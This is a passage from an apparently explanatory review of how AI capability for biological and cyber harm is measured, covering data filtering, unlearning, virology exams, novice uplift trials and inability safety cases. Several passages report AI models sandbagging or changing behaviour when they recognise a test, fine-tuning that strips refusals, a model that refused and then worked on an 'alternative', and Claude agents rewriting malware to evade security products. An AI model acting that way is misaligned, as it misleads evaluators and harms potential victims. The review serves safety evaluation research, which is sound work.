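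Their successes are also hard to interpret, because a model that seems to discover something may have been trained on a description of it. Later knowledge enters the training data through misdated documents, modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered for anachronisms, but their model still contained some details of the Second World War and the fact that Germany was divided afterwards.

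Researchers can check for leaks by measuring how badly a model predicts descriptions of events before and after its cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and also asks the model about each one directly. Prediction errors rise around the cutoff and stay higher afterwards, as expected of a model without leaks. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar rise in models whose training data continued past that date. One of those models had been trained on a collection that included the test text. So a rise in prediction errors isn't enough to show that a model lacks later knowledge.

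Another way to test this is to compare how recent models handle research published before and after their training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI research agents, which work through a task in many steps, did worse on the newer papers in a set of 30. That supports the view that the agents depend heavily on their training data. However, the newer papers may have been harder, and some of the cutoff dates were estimates.

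*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead turns well-known discoveries into puzzles that avoid the field's technical terms. This makes recall harder, but the original papers may still be in the training data, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model derived it.

### Why a measurement is harder to derive than a proof

A model can find a proof by reasoning from its premises, and a computer can check every step. But many facts in laboratory science can't be worked out from anything a model could have read, at least not by any calculation it could carry out.

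Suppose a potter wants a particular glaze, and the result depends on six settings, such as the peak temperature and the rate of cooling. If each setting has five plausible values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. General chemistry might narrow each setting to two values, which leaves 2⁶ = 64. A model that had already applied all the chemistry it knew could not choose among those 64 by reasoning for longer. The potter would have to test combinations in the kiln or find a record left by someone who had. A filter that removed this record from the training data would remove the results of many firings, which the model could not work out by reasoning.

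The potter may know things that nobody has ever written down, such as how the glaze looks through the spyhole when it is ready. An unfiltered model would lack this knowledge too, so filtering doesn't affect whether a model has it.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a modern language model could not have come up with Einstein's assumptions for general relativity. He accepts that it could plausibly work out the theory's consequences if it were given those assumptions. He reasons that Einstein had too little data to generalise from, and that premises can't be deduced because deduction starts from them.

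A study by Mullainathan and his colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of a single law for all of them. This was a specialised model, so its poor result doesn't show what the best general models can do. Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap rests on a historical case study, not an experiment. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which came four months later, also weakens the claim that models can't form new concepts, although a small abstraction in mathematics is a much smaller step than a new theory of gravity.

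The debate about Einstein is also only loosely related to filtering. A model that can't rediscover relativity could still work out a missing laboratory fact, because that doesn't require a new theory of nature. But if the fact depends on a measurement, even a model that could rediscover relativity might be unable to supply it.

This obstacle is smaller when a model can arrange its own measurements. Some research groups are building systems in which AI plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the results lead to new hypotheses. A model in such a laboratory could test the 64 glazes.

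### An experiment that would separate the two

No published study has tested how much removed knowledge a capable model can recover by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their filtered models to follow instructions and tested them mainly on short questions, so those models are poor candidates for such a test.

A better test would use a harmless subject, such as ceramics, and two matched models trained to reason at length. One model's pretraining data would exclude the subject. Before the test, experts would sort the missing facts into those that follow from general science and those that someone had to measure. Both models would answer questions about these facts without a search tool, first immediately and then after long reasoning.

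If the critics of filtering are right, reasoning should close most of the gap between the models, even for measured facts. If the need for measurement is the obstacle, reasoning should shrink the gap only for facts that follow from theory. To test hands-on knowledge, people would also have to follow each model's instructions and see whether the glaze came out right.

Researchers could also remove knowledge by date, so they wouldn't have to decide which documents belong to a subject. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes separate models of scientific and technical text for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web pages produced by the end of that year. A finding first published in 2020 would be missing from the 2019 model's data. These models only fill in hidden words, so they can't reason through a problem. But researchers could train more capable models on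 data divided the same way.

### An exam with the passage supplied

A model that didn't learn a fact in training can still use it if the fact is in its prompt. To measure how much this weakens filtering, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 proxy biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test without the abstracts (closed-book) and with them (open-book).

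The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version. The filtered models had stored very little about the subject, but they could read a technical abstract well enough to find an answer in it.

The test is weaker evidence about harder kinds of reading. The researchers meant the questions to be trivial to answer with the abstract, and they had already found the right passage. A filtered model might do much worse with a full paper that assumes specialist knowledge, or with ten papers that disagree.

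Unlike filtering, an unlearning method called circuit breaking made models less likely to answer the questions correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

For a closed model, the ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use science out of the training data, then connect the model to a database of that science only for trusted users. The company would need just one model and could withdraw access at any time.

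### Agents that can search the web

An agent with a search tool can find its own passages. A low closed-book score is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent can do with information that is easy to find online, and Wei gave this as one reason to expect filtering to matter less over time. Filtering should remain more useful for knowledge that is hard to find, such as results behind paywalls or in papers that nobody has put online. A company that runs a closed model can restrict what the search tool returns, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because users can connect the model to any tool.

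O'Brien and colleagues add in a footnote that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift. This argument is convincing for the questions in their test, since the abstract was supposed to make them trivial for a non-expert. It is less convincing when a person wouldn't know what to search for, couldn't tell good sources from bad ones or couldn't understand what they found.

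### What a model adds to a search engine

A model can help at each of those points. It can turn a vaguely worded problem into the terms specialists use, and search for them in several languages. It can read far more documents than a person has time for, and explain a difficult passage or adapt it to the user's circumstances.

Choosing the sources can take a lot of work. Google Research's *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* describes how a team set up two AI systems to answer only from selected papers on high-temperature superconductors. Experts suggested 15 review articles, which cited about 3,300 other works. The team then used Google's Gemini model to separate experimental studies from theoretical ones, which left 1,726 sources. A newcomer with an ordinary search engine would lack both the experts' starting list and an easy way to sort thousands of papers.

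Models also misinterpret what they know, and a search tool won't necessarily correct those mistakes. In Normand and colleagues' medication reviews, for example, most failures came from misjudging the patient's situation, so better access to documents would probably have prevented only some of them.

Filtering could also make a model worse at searching. A model that has read almost nothing about a subject may not know which terms to look up, or which of two conflicting papers to trust. The open-book test couldn't detect this problem, because the researchers chose the passage. If the problem is large, filtering would give some protection against agents with web access, but otherwise a few searches would undo most of the filter's effect.

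The available measurements don't show which is true. Neither *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* nor Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4 with search tools compare filtered models with unfiltered ones. Giving a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and the same long tasks would show how much stored knowledge still matters when a model can look things up.

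## Does answering expert questions show that a model helps with real tasks?

A model that can recall or look up a fact may still not help anyone use it. To test whether models help, researchers use written exams, computer-based tasks that a model carries out itself, and trials in which people work with or without a model. Models now score more than twice as high as human experts on exams about practical virology. But in the largest published laboratory trial, novices with models from mid-2025 did not finish the work more often than novices who had only the internet.

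### Exams about laboratory problems

WMDP questions have four options with one right answer, and they mostly test background knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true statements and no others. The version in use in April 2026 has 322 questions, some with images. They cover methods with both harmful and beneficial uses but leave out overtly hazardous material.

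Guessing helps much less in this format than on WMDP. Someone who guesses whether each statement is true has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten statements. The format also magnifies differences in knowledge. If a person or model judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*ⁿ. With six statements, a *p* of 0.78 gives a score of about 23%, roughly what experts get on the VCT, and a *p* of 0.90 gives 53%, roughly what leading models get. A model with more than twice an expert's score may therefore make about half as many mistakes on individual statements.

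The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading reasoning model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters on biological content switched off. The model outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before.

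Open-weight models have since reached similar scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 of them, including Beam, from the company Reflection. On the VCT questions without images, the best model scored 56.4%, Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21.1%. The table compares Beam and GPT-5.5 on four of SecureBio's exams.

| Exam | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Beam | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | 52% (text only) | 22% |
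| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | 61% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 56.2% | 48.5% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, with free-form answers | 53.2% | 37.9% | 14% |

The expert figures are approximate reference scores because experts often answered only questions suited to their own field. Beam was tested on a revised version of the VCT, so its score is not strictly comparable with GPT-5.5's.

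The free-form answers in the last row matter because models used to do worse without statements to choose from. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model in its comparison beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. But every model scored below the median expert, who got 42%, on 108 open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. The questions also differed, so the format may explain only part of the difference. By 2026, the best models were well ahead of experts on free-form questions too.

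Even on a free-form exam, the question writer has done part of the model's work by identifying the problem, describing it in technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not be able to do any of that.

### Tasks that a model carries out itself

SecureBio also tests models as agents that can run code and use specialist software. Its ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot. A second set, ABLE, has nine tasks in which the agent uses biological AI models to redesign proteins.

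GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on ABC-Bench but did not set a new record on any of the three tasks. It reasoned well about the biology but sometimes failed because of a simple slip, such as wrong indentation in a script. On ABLE, it performed about as well as other frontier models in the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Some refusals also contained part of the answer. In one ABLE task, the model said in every run that it was refusing, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Counting such responses as failures underestimates what the model can do, but excluding them leaves few results to analyse.

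Exam scores poorly predicted how well Beam would do as an agent. It ranked first of the 13 open-weight models on the human pathogen exam and tied for third on the VCT, but came eleventh on both DNA tasks that Reflection ran. GLM-5.2, by contrast, had the best VCT score and passed every attempt at fragment design. Each task had only ten DNA sequences, so small differences in rank mean little. Beam still solved all ten fragment design problems at least once in three attempts, and 82% of its completed attempts succeeded.

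A jury of three language models graded the screening task. Beam's average score was 27.9%, or 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence counted. Only a user who can recognise a good attempt would get close to the higher score. Both tasks also take place entirely on a computer, so a design that passes the checks may still fail in a laboratory, and a supplier might reject the order.

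### Trials with people

Two research teams ran uplift trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues had them solve biology problems on a computer, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had them work in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Developers also run trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's, which compared written plans for attacks. Reflection ran a much smaller planning trial before it released Beam.

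| Trial | Participants | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | 57 novices | 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Internet only | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Internet only | 5.2% finished with models and 6.6% without (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
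| Gupta and colleagues, written plans | 527 non-experts | One unnamed pre-release model | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, written plans | 20 people without a science education | Beam and Kimi K3, both open-weight | Each other | Median score of zero in both groups |

### A large gain on the computer

Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, compared with 22% for experts.

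The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology exam, novices with models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. About half of the participants with models said they were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. The medical trial described earlier found a similar gap between the models' knowledge and what members of the public got out of them.

Models gave no measurable benefit on one long virology problem, where participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Participants had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. The explanation fits the open-book results on filtered models, but an omission in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also weakened this part of the trial.

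The overall estimate comes from only 57 people. Ten participants without a science background answered the written exams, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. All of them knew which condition they were in.

### Little difference in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together simulate how a laboratory produces a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or instructors. The researchers randomly chose which participants could use language models, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The developers' safety classifiers were off.

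The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. The interval around that result is wide enough that models could have cut the completion rate to a quarter of what it was without them or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

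Models did seem to help people make progress. In the cell-growing task, which used human cells, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

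People with models did better at growing cells, but not at completing all three core tasks. The published percentages imply that about 53 people with models and 42 without succeeded at growing cells, but only four of the 53 and five of the 42 also completed the other two tasks. One of those tasks required participants to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right materials, and the models often got both wrong.

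*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The two trials suggest the same, but they used different measures and different kinds of participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both trials used models that are now well over a year old. The review reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure, which suggests that the laboratory result may be out of date.

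### Plans that nobody carried out

In Amazon's trial, most participants had taken a relevant university course but had no degree in the subject. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and found in a second round of tests that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

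Biological plans showed the least improvement. The strict rule could have missed a smaller real benefit, but it also somewhat reduces the risk of chance findings among many comparisons. The chemical results are the most informative about exams. Experts rated 69% of the model's chemical contributions as at least as good as expert instruction, yet the plans did not meet the test for material uplift. Good instructions may add little if people can find similar ones online.

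Reflection's trial shows that novices can do very badly with a model that does well on exams, but it had no group without a model, so it can't measure uplift over the internet alone. Beam and Kimi K3 both scored more than 50% on the VCT's text questions, yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero after five hours of planning. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Participants who scored zero may have asked the wrong questions, the models may have refused or given poor advice, or the scoring may have been too strict to register partial progress.

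Experts could benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, but none of these four trials tested experts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model's help limited for people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have the expertise. Anthropic judges that the stronger Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

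### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people seldom write down, either because nobody thinks to do so or because it is hard to put into words. A technician may know from experience what healthy cells look like, or how to move them between containers without contaminating them. Apprentices usually learn these skills by watching someone else.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can supply tacit knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be making a lack of specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge less of a barrier. The VCT, on which models beat experts, is designed to test tacit knowledge as well as facts. Hong and colleagues reply that exams of this kind don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can apply good advice in a laboratory.

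Some of the disagreement comes from using one term for both unpublished knowledge and hands-on skill. An experienced virologist may know the usual cause of a strange result without ever having published it. An exam question can test that knowledge, and a model can state it. A person needs practice to develop steady hands and a trained eye, even with perfect advice. The VCT is good evidence that models have much of this unpublished knowledge, but it provides little evidence about hands-on skill.

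The laboratory trial gives mixed evidence on how much manual skill matters. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text only describes. People who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But more than half of the novices without models succeeded at that task, though experts had expected it to be hard to learn without a mentor. The worst difficulties with the DNA task came from wrong sequences and materials, which are errors of analysis that better models could fix without improving anyone's manual skill.

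### Why cybersecurity is different

The quick feedback that helps developers train models to write code also helps an agent during a computer attack. An attempt to break into a system usually succeeds or fails within seconds, so the agent can keep trying until something works. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, a participant could wait up to a day for a sequencing result, and cells need several days to grow. When an experiment fails, it may also be unclear why.

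Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes real attacks in which Claude models did much of the work. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had agents test whether security products could detect its software, then rewrite the software until the products no longer detected it. A criminal group stole login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These cases are stronger evidence of ability than an exam score because the model's actions led to a real break-in.

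They still don't measure uplift as a trial does, because nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without a model. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That is plausible given the speed of the thefts, but it is the company's own estimate.

In a weapons case from the same report, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and tested the software in a simulation. The field test apparently failed, and the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why. The case falls between the two fields because the software was easy to check on a computer, but the rocket had to be tested in flight.

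### What records of real use can show

Anthropic's report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had blocked several possible attempts to use its technology for such research, which fits the first two cases better than the other three. Classifiers blocked the requests that prompted the first investigation, and in the second case they restricted a researcher to older, weaker models. In the other three, the work went ahead largely unimpeded because the classifiers target known weapons, not every subject with a possible harmful use. Anthropic later banned accounts involved in the cases.

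The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. Over several weeks, one of them exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models about planning studies, analysing data and writing up results. Anthropic estimates that this help was "primarily clerical". In another case, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan.

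Such records can show what people asked for and what the model produced. They also show that some researchers valued the help enough to get around restrictions on their region. But Anthropic could not tell from a grant application whether the work succeeded in a laboratory, or how long the scientists would have taken without Claude. The scientists were also already trained, so these cases provide little evidence about novices.

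The sample is also far from representative, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases from the activity it had detected, which would exclude users who hid their purpose better. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Cases like these are useful for deciding what to test because they show which tasks people give a model, in this case mostly planning, analysis and writing.

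### Which results the training data could have predicted

Outsiders can't search the training data of the commercial models in these trials, so any judgment about what a search would have predicted involves some hindsight. A search would probably have predicted good scores on the molecular biology exam, since a great many papers and manuals describe routine methods. It would have predicted VCT scores less well. Finding plenty of virology in a corpus is no reason to expect a model to beat specialists at troubleshooting, and a search for know-how that people seldom write down would find little.

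A search of the training data also could not have predicted some of GPT-5.5's research suggestions. When SecureBio's experts gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a then-unpublished study. The model must have worked from related research and general principles of experimental design.

In the laboratory trial, an auditor might have guessed that models would help more with growing cells than with the design problem, because instructions for growing cells are common in text and no document would contain the answer to a problem the organisers had created for the trial. The low completion rate would have been much harder to foresee. Even the specialists and experienced forecasters whom the organisers consulted expected 27% of the people with models to finish, about five times the actual figure.

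A training corpus contains no information about how well a particular person will use the model. In molecular biology, a model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, though the systems were trained on the same kinds of data. A list of training documents also doesn't show refusals, scripting errors or differences between attempts.

A corpus search can most confidently predict that a model will know widely published facts. The model may add least with these facts, because a person can easily find them with a search engine. A model is likely to add more when information is scattered or hard to interpret, and in those cases the number of documents poorly predicts what the model can do.

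## How should data audits and behavioural tests be combined?

A data audit can document what a developer left out of the corpus, but it reveals little about what the model can do. Behavioural tests measure that, though a model can score low on a task it is able to do. The two methods mostly fail for different reasons, so using both is better than using one alone, unless both overlook the same thing.

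### Why an able model can get a low score

Refusals can make a test score meaningless. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure what it knew. Human experts scored about 20%. Wallace and colleagues trained a version that no longer refused and was better at biology, and it beat the experts, though part of that gain came from the extra biology training.

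Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, can be hard to notice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, argues that unless researchers report their elicitation methods, a claim about a model's abilities applies only to the set-up they tested. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some long tasks much more than changing the model version did. A test that allows one attempt and no tools could easily miss an ability that a patient user would find. Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is, because some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

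A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some frontier systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. In its clearest example, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. That example concerns behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators could not reliably identify models trained to underperform, although a little further training restored the models' full performance. Evaluators may therefore be able to correct for sandbagging without detecting it, but a model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training might respond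 differently to that further training.

### Hidden or never learned?

Unlearning can lower a model's score without erasing the knowledge behind it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested two unlearning methods on biology. In most cases, 100 steps of further training on unrelated web text restored the scores to their original level, so the model must have retained most of the answers after unlearning.

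In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a stricter check. They applied unlearning to facts such as the years of major 20th-century events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing some of these facts doesn't reveal the others, so the model could do well only if it still stored the ones it was tested on. The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy. Guessing accounts for some of that figure because the questions were multiple-choice, but the result still indicates that little was erased.

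Deeb and Roger also warn about a common way of testing unlearning, which is to teach a model invented facts in fine-tuning and then remove them. Their results suggest that such tests overstate how durable unlearning is for facts learned in pretraining.

Newer studies report the same weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that harmless training data that doesn't overlap with the removed text can bring that text back. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), several methods suppressed hazardous knowledge in a base model, but most of it returned after 250 million tokens of the routine fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. A developer could therefore undo its own safeguard by accident. This can happen because later training adjusts the same parameters that unlearning changed.

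A model that never saw the text usually takes longer to catch up. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text each version needed to predict biology articles as well as the ordinary model.

| How the developers removed biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
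|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |

Models needed about seven times as much training to recover the knowledge after filtering, and the much broader filter increased this only a little. The filtered models did catch up, though. The advantage of filtering also varies widely between studies. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on 305 million tokens of biology papers, while a few hours of training on viral sequences undid the effect of filtering in protein models.

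*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of the difference between fine-tuning that teaches a model something new and fine-tuning that only brings out stored knowledge. In practice, evaluators need a comparison because, as Deeb and Roger note, the number of steps a model took to recover doesn't by itself show whether it was remembering or learning. A matched model that never saw the text would provide that comparison, which is another reason for developers to train small filtered models even if they don't plan to release one.

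### What an inability argument has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of the argument for AI models. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. In other forms, the developer accepts that the model might be able to do it, and relies on safeguards or on evidence that the model behaves well.

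Their template covers cyberattacks, but most of it would also apply to biology. The developer starts with the easiest ways the model could help cause serious harm, such as helping someone without technical training find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything harder. The developer then chooses proxy tasks and shows that success on them is a good predictor of real-world success. It also sets a threshold, for instance that an untrained person working with the model should not do as well as an apprentice security specialist. Finally, the developer has to show that the model stayed below the threshold and that the evaluators elicited its best performance.

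Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways in which each step could fail. Commercial pressure might lead a company to choose tasks that its model does badly. A government might have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators and get better performance from the model. One remedy is to set the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not invalidate the argument.

Few developers have published a full inability argument. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for faults in the argument. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks,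 but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They added that when nobody can inspect how a model works, behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have had further evidence. Their objection would apply equally to a claim that a model can't help with a biological weapon.

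When a model fails a test, a record of filtering can support the conclusion that it lacks the knowledge. If the developer removed the relevant text before training, the model is less likely to have knowledge that the test missed. The record is not enough on its own, because the filter may have missed documents or the model may have worked out the answer from other text. A strong test, which includes fine-tuning, can reveal either problem. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that resistance to many kinds of tampering would help show that a model lacks an ability instead of suppressing it.

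The record has to be detailed, because a bare statement that a company filtered out CBRN material supports almost no conclusions. It should state what the developer tried to remove and how many hazardous documents the filter misses in the corpus itself, rather than in a clean test set. It should also cover text the developer added after the main stage of pretraining, including text written by other models.

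### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows what a strong test of a model with filtered training data can involve. Before releasing the model, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

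They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat.

Further training raised the biology scores considerably, partly by removing refusals. Even so, the trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and human experts were still better at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four exams from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. The cybersecurity training made little difference. No version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's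 model card, the company's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, but warned that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level of capability.

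The study is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals. But it leaves the value of the filter almost unknown, because OpenAI didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison and never trained the model on the documents that the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding those documents back might have improved the model further, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Training on the missing text is also the obvious next step for an attacker who knows what the model lacks. OpenAI was well placed to try this because, unlike an attacker, it wouldn't have had to find the documents.

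The result is also valid only for a limited time. An inability argument for an open-weight model has to hold against training methods and datasets that don't exist yet, whereas a company with a closed model can repeat its tests and withdraw access if the results change.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Every number in it is an assumption, chosen for illustration.

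Suppose that evaluators want to know whether a model can do a certain hazardous task, and initially put the chance at 30%. An audit then finds no relevant text in the corpus. The chance of such a clean audit is 0.4 if the model is able to do the task and 0.8 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is able falls to:

(0.30 × 0.4) / (0.30 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 18%

The model then fails a strong test. The chance of failure is 0.1 if the model is able and 0.95 if it isn't, so the result is:

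(0.176 × 0.1) / (0.176 × 0.1 + 0.824 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

The test changes the estimated chance that the model is able far more than the audit does. A failed test alone would have lowered it from 30% to about 4%, and the clean audit roughly halves that. The next table gives the chance after each combination of results.

| | Model fails the test | Model passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit finds nothing | 2% | 79% |
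| Audit finds relevant text | 12% | 96% |

Under these assumptions, a clean audit can't outweigh a model's success on a strong test. When the two conflict in this way, evaluators should search the corpus again, because either the first search missed something or the model reached the answer another way. If a model fails a strong test, the presence of hazardous text in its training data is a poor reason to treat it as dangerous, although a 12% chance may still be far too high if the possible harm is a pandemic.

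The calculation assumes that, among models with the ability, those with a clean audit are no more likely than the others to fail the test. This may well be false. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the filter's keywords came from papers collected for the WMDP project, and the main test was the WMDP benchmark. If the project's experts overlooked a kind of hazard, the filter would leave text about it in the corpus and the test would have no questions about it.

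If some capable models have their ability through a route that neither the audit nor the test covers, both methods would give the same results for those models as for models without the ability. It would then be less reassuring when a model has a clean audit and goes on to fail the test.

| Share of able models that both methods overlook | Chance that the model is able after a clean audit and a failed test |
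|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |

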